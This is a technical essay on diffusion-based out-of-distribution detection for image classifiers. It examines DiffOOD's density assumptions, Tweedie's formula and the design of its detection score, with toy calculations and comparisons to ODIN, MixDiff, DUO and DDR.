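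The drawback of relying on the label is clearest at t = 1,000, where x̂ is a random picture of the predicted class and has nothing else in common with x. Averaged over many runs, the classifier's confidence on x̂ would be the same for every input with that label. The confidence drift would then equal a constant for the class minus the confidence on x, so within each class the detector would rank inputs by their original confidence, which is the score it was meant to improve on.

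A single t may also suit some classes better than others. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) reports that denoising fixes whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle at roughly double the noise level at which it fixes the kind of animal. Noising and denoising an image of a cat may therefore turn it into a dog at a noise level too low to turn it into a truck. In the ImageNet experiments of *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026), the switch came at lower noise levels for smaller regions of an image, so a small object may lose its identity at a lower noise level than a large one.

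One could estimate a suitable t without OOD examples. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how uncertain the class is given the noisy image. With ten equally common classes, this uncertainty rises from 0 for a clean image to log 10, or about 2.3, for pure noise, rising fastest around the class transition. Liu and colleagues instead compared detection results on OOD datasets at different noise levels.

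Detectors that measure reconstruction error instead of a classifier's response also require a choice of noise level. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) avoids this choice by reconstructing each input from a range of noise levels and combining the errors. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) argues for low noise levels when the InD and OOD images are both satellite photographs. Such images share a coarse appearance, so the informative differences are in the details.

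### Gradient steps and mixed images

ODIN's small shift of every pixel value towards higher confidence has a simple formula. If S(x) is the top softmax probability after temperature scaling, the altered image is

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S(x))

where the gradient ∇ₓ log S(x) contains the rate at which log S changes with each pixel value, and η is the step size. For small η, log S rises by approximately η times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for InD images, even when an InD and an OOD image start with the same softmax probability, so the step separates them. They tried step sizes only up to 0.004, and detection deteriorated when the step was too large for the approximation to hold.

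Temperature scaling corrects a different problem. A CIFAR-10 picture of a dog tends to have a fairly high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck", while an OOD image's logits, apart from the largest, are often closer together. For a given average gap between the largest logit and the others, a wider spread among the others lowers the top softmax probability. This effect reduces the classifier's confidence on InD images at ordinary temperatures, but is negligible at high temperatures.

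*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) applied the same kind of step to a classifier with an extra output for its confidence. During training, the network could receive part of the correct answer in exchange for a penalty, so it learned to output low confidence on images it was likely to misclassify. A small step towards higher confidence again affected InD images more than OOD ones.

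Both methods need much less computation than running a diffusion model, but they depend on the classifier's gradient. If a feature has no effect on the classifier's output, the gradient for that feature is zero, so a gradient step can only measure how sensitive the prediction is to features the classifier uses. DiffOOD's diffusion model was trained on whole images and can alter a feature whether or not it affects the classifier's output.

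Mixing the input with another image needs neither a gradient nor a generative model. Lee, Byun and colleagues introduce one such method, MixDiff, in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*. In one of their examples, a classifier with no "train" class confidently labels a train as a bus. MixDiff blends a picture of a camel, pixel by pixel, into both the train image and a picture of a real bus. The evidence for "bus" weakens much more in the train image than in the bus image. The detection score is the difference in the classifier's uncertainty between the two blends, averaged over several auxiliary images like the camel and several mixing proportions. MixDiff adds this to an existing score.

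The real bus is necessary because a blend of a bus and a camel is itself an unusual image, which alone may make the classifier less certain. Comparing both blends cancels some of this effect. When Lee and colleagues left out the comparison, or replaced the bus with a random InD image, detection got worse. DiffOOD can compare x̂ directly with x because denoising is supposed to produce an ordinary-looking picture, though it also relies on the predicted class.

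MixDiff raised the average AUROC of a score based on the entropy of the predicted probabilities from 89.1% to 90.0% across five benchmarks. The gain is modest, but two extra classifier runs were enough for an improvement on CIFAR-100. MixDiff also works when a remote service returns only a predicted label, a setting where ODIN's gradient step is impossible. It works less well if the classifier is uncertain about the reference images, because the change in its output on those images is then a poor standard of comparison.

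## What the method assumes about data density

DiffOOD needs denoising to change OOD images more than InD images, and to change them in ways that affect the classifier. Liu and colleagues expect this because of where the two kinds of image lie relative to the training data. Their reasoning rests on four premises, although they do not number them:

1. Partial noising and denoising moves an input towards regions of high data density.
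2. InD inputs already lie in such regions, so they stay there and keep their class.
3. OOD inputs lie in regions of low density, so denoising moves them a long way.
4. The move changes features that the classifier uses, so its confidence changes.

A theorem supports the first premise for an ideal denoiser. The others are claims about photographs and classifiers, which only evidence can settle.

### Denoising and the density gradient

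Suppose someone picks a training image at random and adds noise to it. Many clean images could have produced the resulting x_t, some more probably than others. Their probability-weighted average, E[x₀ | x_t], is the estimate of the clean image with the smallest expected squared error. Tweedie's formula expresses this estimate through p_t, the density of noisy images at level t:

E[x₀ | x_t] = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

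The derivation has four steps:

1. Each clean image x₀ contributes a Gaussian bump to p_t, centred on √ᾱ_t · x₀ and with variance 1 − ᾱ_t.
2. At x_t, the gradient of that bump's logarithm is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x₀) / (1 − ᾱ_t), which points towards the bump's centre.
3. The gradient of log p_t is the average of these gradients, weighted by the probability of each clean image given x_t. It therefore equals −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · E[x₀ | x_t]) / (1 − ᾱ_t).
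4. Solving this for E[x₀ | x_t] gives the formula.

A diffusion model supplies the gradient. Its network learns to predict noise with the least squared error, so ε_θ approximates the average noise given x_t, and

∇log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The 2023 revision of the preprint omits the square root in this expression. With the root, Tweedie's formula gives exactly the provisional estimate x̃₀ that each denoising step computes. Computing the estimate therefore amounts to shifting the noisy image in the direction where density rises fastest, then dividing by √ᾱ_t to undo the shrinkage from adding noise.

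The density in the formula, p_t, is the density of noisy images. At low noise levels it closely follows the density of clean images, but at high levels the noise spreads the density around each image so widely that separate groups of images merge. Conditioning on a class label replaces p_t with the density of noisy images from that class alone, which keeps the groups apart.

Classifier-free guidance departs further from the theory. Its combined noise prediction gives the gradient of log p_t(x_t) + (1 + ω) · log p_t(c | x_t), where c is the label and ω is as defined earlier. Liu and colleagues use "guidance weight" for the whole factor 1 + ω. The second term is larger for images that clearly belong to the class, so a large ω steers denoising towards unmistakable horses rather than common ones.

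### A class with one feature

To illustrate the premises' prediction in one dimension, suppose a class has a single feature x, normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the classifier's logit for the class equals x. Let the diffusion model receive the class label, and let ᾱ_t = 0.4, roughly its value at t = 300 in the schedule given earlier. The noisy feature then has mean 0.632 × 2 = 1.26 and variance 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.7.

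Consider an input of 6. Tweedie's formula is linear in this example and the added noise averages zero, so we can leave the noise out when computing the mean output:

1. Noising shrinks the input to 0.632 × 6 = 3.79.
2. The density gradient there is −(3.79 − 1.26) / 0.7 = −3.61.
3. Tweedie's formula gives (3.79 − 0.6 × 3.61) / 0.632 = 2.57.

In general, the mean output is 2 + 0.14 · (x − 2), so denoising keeps about 14% of an input's deviation from the class mean. This holds for denoising that adds fresh noise at every step, as DDPM does. Deterministic denoising with very small steps keeps 38%, because it maps the noisy distribution onto the clean one while keeping each point the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Noising multiplies the deviation by 0.63, and denoising multiplies it by 0.5/0.84, or about 0.60.

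| Input and its logit | Mean output with fresh noise | Mean output, deterministic | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.24 | Rises |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.51 | Falls |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the same three behaviours with images. The largest logit stays roughly stable for InD images, even when their pixels change visibly. It rises for OOD images that have none of the class's features, such as a banana that denoising turns into a yellow plane. It falls for OOD images that have a few of those features, such as a digit four that the classifier labels as a cat. A detector that rejects only inputs with low logits would reject the input of 0 in the example but accept the input of 6.

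InD inputs stay in their class in this example. If the inputs follow the class distribution, so do the outputs. But individual inputs can change a lot. An InD input of 3, two standard deviations above the mean, returns to 2.14 on average, so its logit falls by 0.86. An unusual member of a class can therefore show some of the drift expected of an OOD input.

Liu and colleagues argue that denoising can change an InD image as long as the result is still InD. Under that condition, the denoised version x̂ of a cat image is still a plausible cat. However, their detector measures how much the classifier's outputs change, so it also needs those outputs to vary less within a class than they do when denoising turns an OOD image into a member of that class.

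### A feature that the classifier ignores

The classifier in this example uses the only available feature, so it has no perceptron bias. If we add a second feature y, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, that has no effect on the logit, the input (2, 5) has an ordinary logit, but its second feature is ten standard deviations from the class mean.

If the two features are independent, denoising corrects each one separately, and the mean output is (2, 0.71). This removes most of the abnormality, but the average logit is still 2, so there is no mean drift to detect.

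If the features have a correlation of 0.8, the mean output is about (2.50, 0.66). The calculation is easiest along the two diagonals, because the class varies independently along them:

1. Along (1, 1) the class has variance 0.45, and denoising keeps 0.18/0.78 = 23% of a deviation.
2. Along (1, −1) it has variance 0.05, and denoising keeps 0.02/0.62 = 3%.
3. The input's deviation, (0, 5), equals 2.5 · (1, 1) − 2.5 · (1, −1).
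4. Denoising reduces this to 0.58 · (1, 1) − 0.08 · (1, −1), or (0.50, 0.66).

In this class, x is usually high when y is high, so the abnormal y raises the estimate of x and hence the logit. DiffOOD can detect an abnormality in an ignored feature only if that feature is correlated with used features or otherwise statistically dependent on them. The fourth premise therefore assumes such dependence.

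Even with this strong correlation, the drift is small. More than a quarter of InD inputs in this example would have an average logit change of at least 0.5, up or down, over four denoising runs. Detection by reconstruction error would be much easier, since y falls from 5 to 0.66. Photographs have many features, and several small effects on the logits could add up, but the example gives no reason to assume they do.

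The correlation between ignored and used features also has to hold *within* the predicted class, because class-conditional denoising uses only that class's density. Across CIFAR-10, eyes and fur are correlated because animals have both and vehicles have neither. Among cats, nearly every picture shows both, so seeing eyes barely helps predict fur. A class label therefore helps keep InD images in their class but may weaken the correlation.

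### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

The third premise is that OOD inputs lie in regions of low density. Some generative models can estimate the density at a given image, called its likelihood. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that such models can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to InD ones. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) give two reasons for this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Likelihood depends heavily on low-level pixel statistics, and in high dimensions the regions of highest likelihood may contain no InD data.

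A simple case illustrates the second reason. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-sized image were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The image with the highest density would be a uniform grey, with the value 0 everywhere. Its log density would exceed that of an average sample by 3,072/2 = 1,536. Yet samples would almost never come close to it, because nearly all of them would lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from it. The volume at that distance is so much larger that it outweighs the lower density.

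Nalisnick and colleagues responded in 2019 with the idea of typicality. InD data concentrate in a "typical set" whose likelihoods fall within a narrow range, so a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared detectors on 12 pairs of InD and OOD datasets, where likelihood had an average AUROC of 58.4% and a typicality test had 70.1%. The improvement may not come from typicality alone, because the likelihoods came from a diffusion model and the typicality test used another kind of generative model.

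Typicality justifies the use of denoising better than it justifies the use of likelihood. Denoising with fresh noise produces a random draw from the clean images that could have produced x_t, not necessarily the densest of them. In the grey-image case, with ᾱ_t = 0.4, the denoised images are at a distance of about 51 from the grey image, almost as far as ordinary samples, which are at about 55. Here denoising moves the input to a lower density but closer to typical images. The first premise is therefore more accurate if "high density" means "where the data are", and the third is more accurate if "low density" means "away from typical images".

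This repair does not show that OOD inputs move farther than InD ones. In the same example, an ordinary sample is about 61 from its denoised counterpart, compared with 51 for the grey image. The ordinary sample moves farther because noise destroys its random detail, which denoising cannot recover. Likewise, an InD photograph with a lot of fine texture could change more, pixel by pixel, than a plain OOD picture.

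Liu and colleagues observed something similar in their own classifier. Denoising changed its early features about as much for InD inputs as for OOD inputs, but changed its late features more for OOD inputs. They conclude that a diffusion model cannot detect OOD inputs well on its own. On this view, the third premise is about distances in the classifier's late features rather than distances between images.

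### Density depends on the coordinates

Density also depends on the scale used to measure an image. Suppose 60% of images have a brightness between 0 and 1, the other 40% have a brightness between 1 and 2, and both groups are spread evenly. The density is 0.6 in the lower range and 0.4 in the upper one. Stretching the lower range to three times its length reduces its density to 0.2 and leaves the upper range at 0.4. The darker images are now in the sparser region instead of the denser one, although the images themselves haven't changed.

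The choice of coordinates affects DiffOOD. The relevant density is over pixel values for CIFAR and over the latent diffusion model's compressed codes for ImageNet, and these two densities can rank the same images differently. Liu and colleagues use the term "high-density area" in both cases without saying which coordinates they mean.

According to Järve and colleagues, low InD density is the right criterion if OOD data are spread uniformly. The best possible ranking of inputs uses the ratio p_OOD(x) / p_InD(x), where p_OOD and p_InD are the OOD and InD densities. When OOD data are uniform, the numerator is constant, so only the InD density matters and no other score can achieve a higher AUROC. But data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another. In pixel space, uniformly distributed images would look like random static, very unlike the photographs in a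 near-OOD test. Järve and colleagues suspect that suitable coordinates always exist, but leave this for future work.

They tested whether density works better when it is estimated on a classifier's features. They trained a diffusion model on the features that ResNet-18, a small classifier, computes just before its logits, and used it to estimate the density at each image's features. For each benchmark, the table compares the AUROC of this density with the best AUROC among six established detectors.

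| InD dataset | Near-OOD: density | Near-OOD: best of six | Far-OOD: density | Far-OOD: best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.2% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 93.9% |

Density came close to the best detectors on CIFAR-10 but was barely better than guessing on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Poor density estimation probably explains much of that failure, since a single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 70.9% and 77.2%. These results support a link between density and familiarity, but they also show that density is hard to estimate. Moving to the classifier's features has another drawback in the case of perceptron bias, because their density cannot reflect anything the classifier has already discarded.

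### OOD images that are easy to denoise

A denoiser can also restore images unlike any in its training data. Tweedie's formula describes an ideal denoiser, but a real network is trained only on noisy InD images. A lightly noised OOD image may resemble none of them. The network may then smooth flat areas and sharpen edges, as it would for almost any picture, without moving the image towards the training data. Javid and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that learned denoisers adapt to the geometry of each input.

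The DUO detector starts from this problem. In its experiments, networks trained only on the InD dataset denoised images in a single step, at noise levels between 10 and 150. With CIFAR-10 as InD and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 14.8%, so the network restored a house number more accurately than a CIFAR-10 image in about 85% of comparisons. With CIFAR-100 as InD, the AUROC was 12.2%.

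Javid and colleagues explain such reversals by splitting the difference in expected error between OOD and InD images into two parts:

error gap = (D_OOD − D_InD) + ((1 − ᾱ_t)² / ᾱ_t) · E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²

D_OOD is the error that remains when an ideal denoiser for OOD images restores OOD images, and D_InD is its counterpart for InD images. The last term, where q_t is the density of noisy OOD images, is the penalty for using the InD denoiser on OOD images. The density argument relies on this penalty, which is never negative. But if OOD images are easier to denoise, D_OOD − D_InD is negative and can outweigh the penalty. The uniform grey image is an extreme case. With ᾱ_t = 0.4, its expected squared error per pixel value is 0.24, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary sample.

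A second denoiser was trained on house numbers solely to test this explanation. House numbers were indeed easier to denoise than CIFAR images, and using the CIFAR-trained denoiser on them offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage.

Reversals can also occur when OOD inputs lie between groups of InD data. Suppose all InD inputs are at −1 or 1, and an OOD input is at 0. With heavy noise, the ideal one-step estimate is close to 0 for every input because it averages the two possible InD values. The error is then almost 0 for the OOD input and almost 1 for each InD input.

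DiffOOD avoids this particular reversal because it completes the denoising, which ends at −1 or 1 instead of at the average. The OOD input therefore moves by 1. Without a class label, an InD input at 1 is about equally likely to end at either point, so it also moves by 1 on average. If each group is a class, denoising with the correct label returns the InD input to 1. Only the OOD input then moves, which restores the order that the third premise predicts.

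Javid and colleagues' remedy is to measure how sensitive the denoiser is to small changes. Near the midpoint in the example, a slight shift of the noisy input makes one group much more probable than the other. An identity related to Tweedie's formula expresses this exactly: the covariance of the clean image given x_t is proportional to the derivative of the ideal estimate with respect to x_t. DUO applies the idea to features in the middle of the network:

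1. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how the features respond.
2. It adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance, which measure how strongly the features respond in the directions where they respond most.
3. It combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error, using weights set from InD images alone. Rotated and flipped InD images stand in for OOD examples when it chooses the layer and the weights.

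Across the 12 dataset pairs, the average AUROC was 70.4% for reconstruction error alone, 85.6% for sensitivity alone, and 89.7% for the combination. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 83.8%. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the combination raised the AUROC from 14.8% to 98.6%. It remained weak for some pairs, such as CIFAR-100 and photographs of celebrities' faces, where the AUROC was 54.4%.

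A toy example from the same work supports the broader idea of measuring how a feature responds to a change in the input, instead of measuring the feature's value. InD inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their feature equals the input. OOD inputs lie between 2 and 2.5, and their feature is twice the input's distance from 2. Both groups have feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no detector can separate them by feature value. But shifting the input by 0.1 changes the feature by 0.1 for InD inputs and by 0.2 for OOD inputs. DiffOOD also measures a response, but it changes the input much more and measures the effect on a classifier's confidence.

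The reversals still matter for DiffOOD. If denoising returns an OOD image almost unchanged, the classifier's outputs will hardly change either, whatever features it uses. However, an error smaller than that of InD images is not necessarily close to zero, and a small change in a picture can still affect its class. Javid and colleagues also used much less noise than DiffOOD, which sets t to 300 for CIFAR and 600 for ImageNet. At those levels, the diffusion model has to fill in more of the image from what it learned about the training data, which should make OOD images harder to restore faithfully.

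### The density of an image together with its prediction

Rather than ask how common an input is, one can ask how common the input is *together with the model's prediction for it*. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use this joint likelihood to judge predictions in scientific computing. For an input x and a prediction y, it splits into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

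The joint likelihood of an input and a prediction combines the likelihood of the input with the likelihood of the prediction given that input, which is low if the prediction does not suit the input. A heuristic calculation, which assumes among other things that the prediction model generalises well, suggests that prediction errors can be large when the joint likelihood is low. A diffusion model trained on pairs of inputs and correct outputs is used to estimate this likelihood. A new input is paired with its prediction, so the correct output is not needed.

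One test used the wave equation, with a neural network that predicted how a two-dimensional wave develops from its starting shape. The test set included rougher starting shapes than the training set. Predictions with low joint likelihood tended to have large errors, and the pattern held for three other network designs with the same diffusion model. The method flagged an input as OOD if its joint likelihood was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of 32 training examples. The correlation between likelihood and error grew stronger as the diffusion model trained, so an undertrained model would give less reliable warnings.

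DiffOOD is closely related to this idea. For a fixed label c, the gradient of log p(x, c) with respect to the image x equals that of log p(x | c), so class-conditional denoising moves an image towards higher joint density with its predicted label. This suggests a way around the likelihood failures, because an image of a house number might have a high likelihood overall but a low one given the label "horse".

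The evidence for that reply is weak. A class label carries far less information than a predicted wave, so it constrains the image less. When Järve and colleagues gave their feature-space diffusion model class labels, the AUROC of the exact density changed by about 0.1 points or less on the CIFAR benchmarks. On ImageNet-200, the AUROC fell from 52.2% to 50.0% for near-OOD data and from 63.8% to 60.7% for far-OOD data. However, those tests measured likelihood, not the effect of denoising.

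### Training the diffusion model on in-distribution data alone

Tweedie's formula uses the density of the diffusion model's training data, so the model must train on InD data alone for denoising to move inputs towards InD data. Suppose the model in the one-feature example had also trained on an equally large group with mean 6, with no label to separate the two groups. Denoising would then usually return an input of 6 to somewhere near 6, and its logit would hardly change. Similarly, a diffusion model trained on photographs from the whole internet could restore a rickshaw as a rickshaw. A class label would counteract this, but only to the extent that it influenced the output more than the rickshaw still visible through the noise.

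This requirement rules out many freely available image generators and makes the method expensive for a new dataset. Javid and colleagues note the same limitation in DUO, which is hard to use when InD data are scarce or training is expensive. Some other detectors avoid it, such as DiffPath, which measures the shape of the path an image follows between data and noise. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, DiffPath used a single diffusion model, trained on celebrities' faces, for every InD dataset and had an average AUROC of 78.4%. DiffOOD cannot share one model across datasets in this way because the denoised image must resemble the classifier's training data.

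## Turning the change in confidence into a detection score

After denoising, a detector has two images and two sets of classifier outputs, and it needs one number to compare with a threshold. The right number depends on how OOD inputs change. Liu and colleagues predict this with a simplified model of a classifier's last convolutional layer. Each image has six features, drawn as points in a plane. The features typical of a class lie in one region of the plane, the classifier uses only part of that region, and its confidence is the number of points in the used part. Suppose the used part is half of the region and denoising spreads the points evenly over the whole region:

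- An InD image has about three points in the used part. Denoising moves some points out and others in, so the count stays near three.
- An ordinary OOD image has all its points outside the region. Denoising pulls them in, and the count rises from zero to about three.
- An overconfident OOD image happens to have all six points in the used part. Denoising spreads them out, and the count falls to about three.

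The balance for InD images holds only on average. If each point is equally likely to lie in either half of the region, about 22% of InD images have at most one point or at least five points in the used part. Denoising changes that number by two or more on average, so these images look mildly OOD.

### Direction and size of the change

Confidence falls for overconfident OOD images and rises for other OOD images, so a detector that flags only one direction of change misses some of them. For example, suppose the confidence drift is between −1 and 1 for every InD image, +3 for half of the OOD images and −3 for the other half. Ranking by signed drift puts half of the OOD images above all InD images and half below, so the AUROC is 50%, the same as guessing. Ranking by the absolute value of the drift gives an AUROC of 100%.

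The detection score also depends on whether the detector measures confidence as a logit or as a probability. The table uses the earlier single-feature class, whose typical logit is 2, and adds a second class with a fixed logit of 0. The probability of the first class is then the sigmoid of its logit z, 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

| Input | Logit before and after | Drift in logit | Probability before and after | Drift in probability |
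|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical InD | 2 → 2 | 0 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0 |
| Unusual InD | 1 → 1.86 | +0.86 | 0.73 → 0.86 | +0.13 |
| Ordinary OOD | 0 → 1.71 | +1.71 | 0.50 → 0.85 | +0.35 |
| Overconfident OOD | 6 → 2.57 | −3.43 | 0.998 → 0.929 | −0.07 |

The overconfident input has the largest drift in the logit, but its probability drifts less than that of the unusual InD input because the sigmoid is almost flat near certainty. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0025 at 0.9975. A detector based on probabilities would therefore miss the overconfident inputs that motivated the method.

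The largest logit can also stay the same while the rest of the output changes. If denoising changes the logits for cat, dog and horse from (5, 1, 0) to (1, 5, 0), the largest logit is 5 both times, although the prediction has switched from cat to dog. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the change in one number with the norm of the change in the whole vector:

score(x) = Σ_i |z_i(x̂) − z_i(x)|

In this example the score is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The formula works equally well with hidden-layer features in place of the logits, so the detector doesn't need an output that measures confidence.

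A drawback of the norm is that random variation in every logit adds to the score. If each of ten logits fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3 from one denoising run to the next, an InD image scores about 2.4 even though none of its logits has changed systematically.

### The DiffOOD procedure

For a CIFAR-10 image x, the full procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on x, and record its logits and its predicted label.
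2. Apply partial noising and denoising to x at t = 300, with the predicted label as the condition and a guidance factor 1 + ω of 3.
3. Repeat step 2 with new noise until there are four denoised counterparts.
4. Run the classifier on the counterparts, and add up the absolute differences between their logits and those of x.
5. Flag x as OOD if the total exceeds the threshold.

For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues set t to 600 and the guidance factor to 6. They also compare hidden-layer features instead of logits, and cap each feature value at 0.3 so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the sum. Their code generates the counterparts and scores them with separate commands, so a user can try a different layer without denoising the images again.

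Step 4 of the paper's pseudocode covers a single counterpart and doesn't specify how to combine four. One could average the four outputs and then measure the change, or measure the four changes and average their sizes. Suppose the largest logit of an InD image changes by +0.6, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.5 in the four runs. The average change is 0, but the average size is 0.45. For an OOD image with changes of 1.4, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.9, both methods give 1.7. Averaging the outputs first therefore separates the two images better, because it cancels random changes but keeps systematic ones. It also fits Liu and colleagues' reason for repeating the process, which is to remove the random error in denoising.

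For the one-feature class, suppose the detector flags any input whose logit drift, averaged over the runs, is larger than 1 in either direction, and each denoising step adds fresh noise. The detector wrongly flags 12.7% of InD inputs with one run and 4.3% with four. Detection of the ordinary OOD input, whose expected drift is 1.71, improves from 93% to almost 100%. Even with unlimited runs, the detector would wrongly flag 2.0% of InD inputs, because some are unusual members of their class and drift towards its mean however many runs are averaged. Each run also requires its own pass through the diffusion model, so later runs take as much computation as the first but improve the results less.

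### The energy ratio and feature distance in DDR

*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also compares a classifier's responses to x and x̂, but replaces the plain norm with two measures based on the classifier's training data and its energy. Its detector, DDR, conditions the diffusion model on the predicted label, as DiffOOD does.

The measure for the logits is a ratio of the energies E(z) defined earlier:

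r = E(z_x) / E(z_x̂)

For an InD image, the two energies should be similar, so r should be close to 1. An OOD image should have a lower energy than its denoised counterpart, which makes r smaller than 1. Fang and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the energies for ImageNet and for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs they use as OOD data.

The measure for the features is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as large if it is large relative to the normal variation in that direction:

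d = √((h_x − h_x̂)ᵀ Σ⁺ (h_x − h_x̂))

Here h_x and h_x̂ are the features just before the logits, Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the features do not vary in some directions. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a change of 2 in the first gives a distance of 1 and the same change in the second gives a distance of 4, whereas the plain norm is 2 for both.

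Before the comparison, DDR cleans up the representation of x̂. It finds the directions that account for 90% of the variance in the training features and removes everything in h_x̂ that lies outside them:

h̃ = U Uᵀ (h_x̂ − μ) + μ

The columns of U are the main directions, and μ is the average training feature vector. For example, if μ is zero and the only main direction is the diagonal (1, 1), the projection turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). DDR projects the logits of x̂ in the same way. Both projections are meant to remove artefacts of the diffusion model that do not resemble the training data. DDR does not project the representation of x, because this could erase the abnormality that reveals an OOD image.

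This projection sets h̃ equal to μ in every direction outside the main ones, so in those directions the difference h_x − h̃ is the deviation of x's features from the training average. The Mahalanobis distance gives these low-variance directions full weight. Part of DDR's feature distance would therefore be the same whatever image the diffusion model produced, and good results for this measure may not come from the denoising.

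The final score combines the two measures so that higher values indicate InD:

S(x) = λ/d + (1 − λ) · r

Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, after rescaling the two terms to a common range with statistics from InD test images.

The ratio r depends on the direction of the change, so it has the same weakness as a signed difference. If denoising raises an ordinary OOD image's energy from 8 to 16, r is 0.5 and the image looks OOD. But if denoising lowers an overconfident image's energy from 20 to 10, r is 2 and the image looks more typical than an InD image with a ratio of 1. The feature distance may still identify it as OOD, but the term λ/d cannot fall below zero before rescaling, so a high enough ratio can outweigh it. The absolute value of log r would be the same in both cases, 0.69.

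Examples from Fang and colleagues suggest that in other cases, each measure can detect inputs that the other misses. Pictures of text documents resembled book covers closely enough to pass the energy test, but the diffusion model turned them into natural scenes, which produced a large feature distance. For some natural photographs, the feature distance was unremarkable, but the energy ratio identified them as out-of-distribution. In one of these, denoising had turned a cockatiel, a small parrot, into a hamster.

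Fang and colleagues are less clear about how much noise DDR adds. They describe noising as a process that ends in pure noise. They specify 24 denoising steps, but this number determines how finely the model removes the noise, not how much of the original image survives. If DDR starts denoising from pure noise, it has the drawback already described for t = 1,000. Among images with the same label, the ratio would mostly reflect E(z_x), the ordinary energy score, which needs no diffusion model.

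### Measuring the change in the image itself

Other diffusion-based detectors compare the two images directly. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, whose method later papers call DDPM-OOD, reconstructs the input from many noise levels and combines the errors. LMD, the inpainting detector of Zhenzhen Liu, Zhou and colleagues, hides part of the image and has the diffusion model fill the gap. A model trained on faces should fill a gap in a face convincingly, but should fill a gap in a picture of something else with content that does not match the original.

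DiffGuard (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is closer to DiffOOD. It uses the classifier during denoising to steer the image towards the predicted label. If the label is right, the image can stay much as it was, but if the classifier has labelled a rickshaw as a horse, the steering should create a visible mismatch in meaning between the original and the result. DiffGuard measures this mismatch by comparing the two images, whereas DiffOOD runs the classifier again and measures its response.

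According to Fang and colleagues, all three detectors rely on measures of visual similarity. Two such measures are SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate, general-purpose network extracts from the two images. They argue that visual similarity is the wrong thing to measure, because a detailed InD photograph can change more than an OOD image that shares local texture with the training data. They show examples in which LMD, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, filled the gaps in OOD photographs almost perfectly.

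The classifier's features filter out much of this irrelevant detail, but they also filter out whatever the classifier ignores. In the earlier example with an ignored feature, denoising changed the input greatly but the logit only slightly. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether irrelevant detail or ignored features cause more errors.

### What drift adds to the initial confidence

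An ordinary OOD image has low confidence from the start, so a detector could flag it without denoising. The drift is worth computing only if it contains information that the original output lacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) examined this question for much simpler changes to the image. They rotated each image by two degrees, adjusted its brightness and contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it as a JPEG. Their consistency score averages two quantities: the share of these six perturbations that leave the predicted label unchanged, and one minus the average change in the top softmax probability.

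Most of their experiments concern misclassified images from known classes, not OOD images. The theory starts from the margin γ, the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up, and the displacement Δ, the vector of changes in the logits:

1. For a new class to win, its logit must gain at least γ on the logit of the original class.
2. The smallest displacement that achieves this lowers the original class by γ/2 and raises its rival by γ/2. Its length is γ/√2.
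3. A change of label therefore requires γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

With a margin of 3, for example, the displacement must have a length of at least 2.12. The original output already gives the margin, so perturbing the image can add only the displacement. Suppose that, among images with identical original logits, the displacements follow the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong. Kalita and Singh prove that no score using the displacements can then have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits alone.

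To test the condition, they sorted images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC across 84 runs was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The consistency score was therefore a poor substitute for confidence. On convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained, it detected errors with an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for the maximum softmax probability, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

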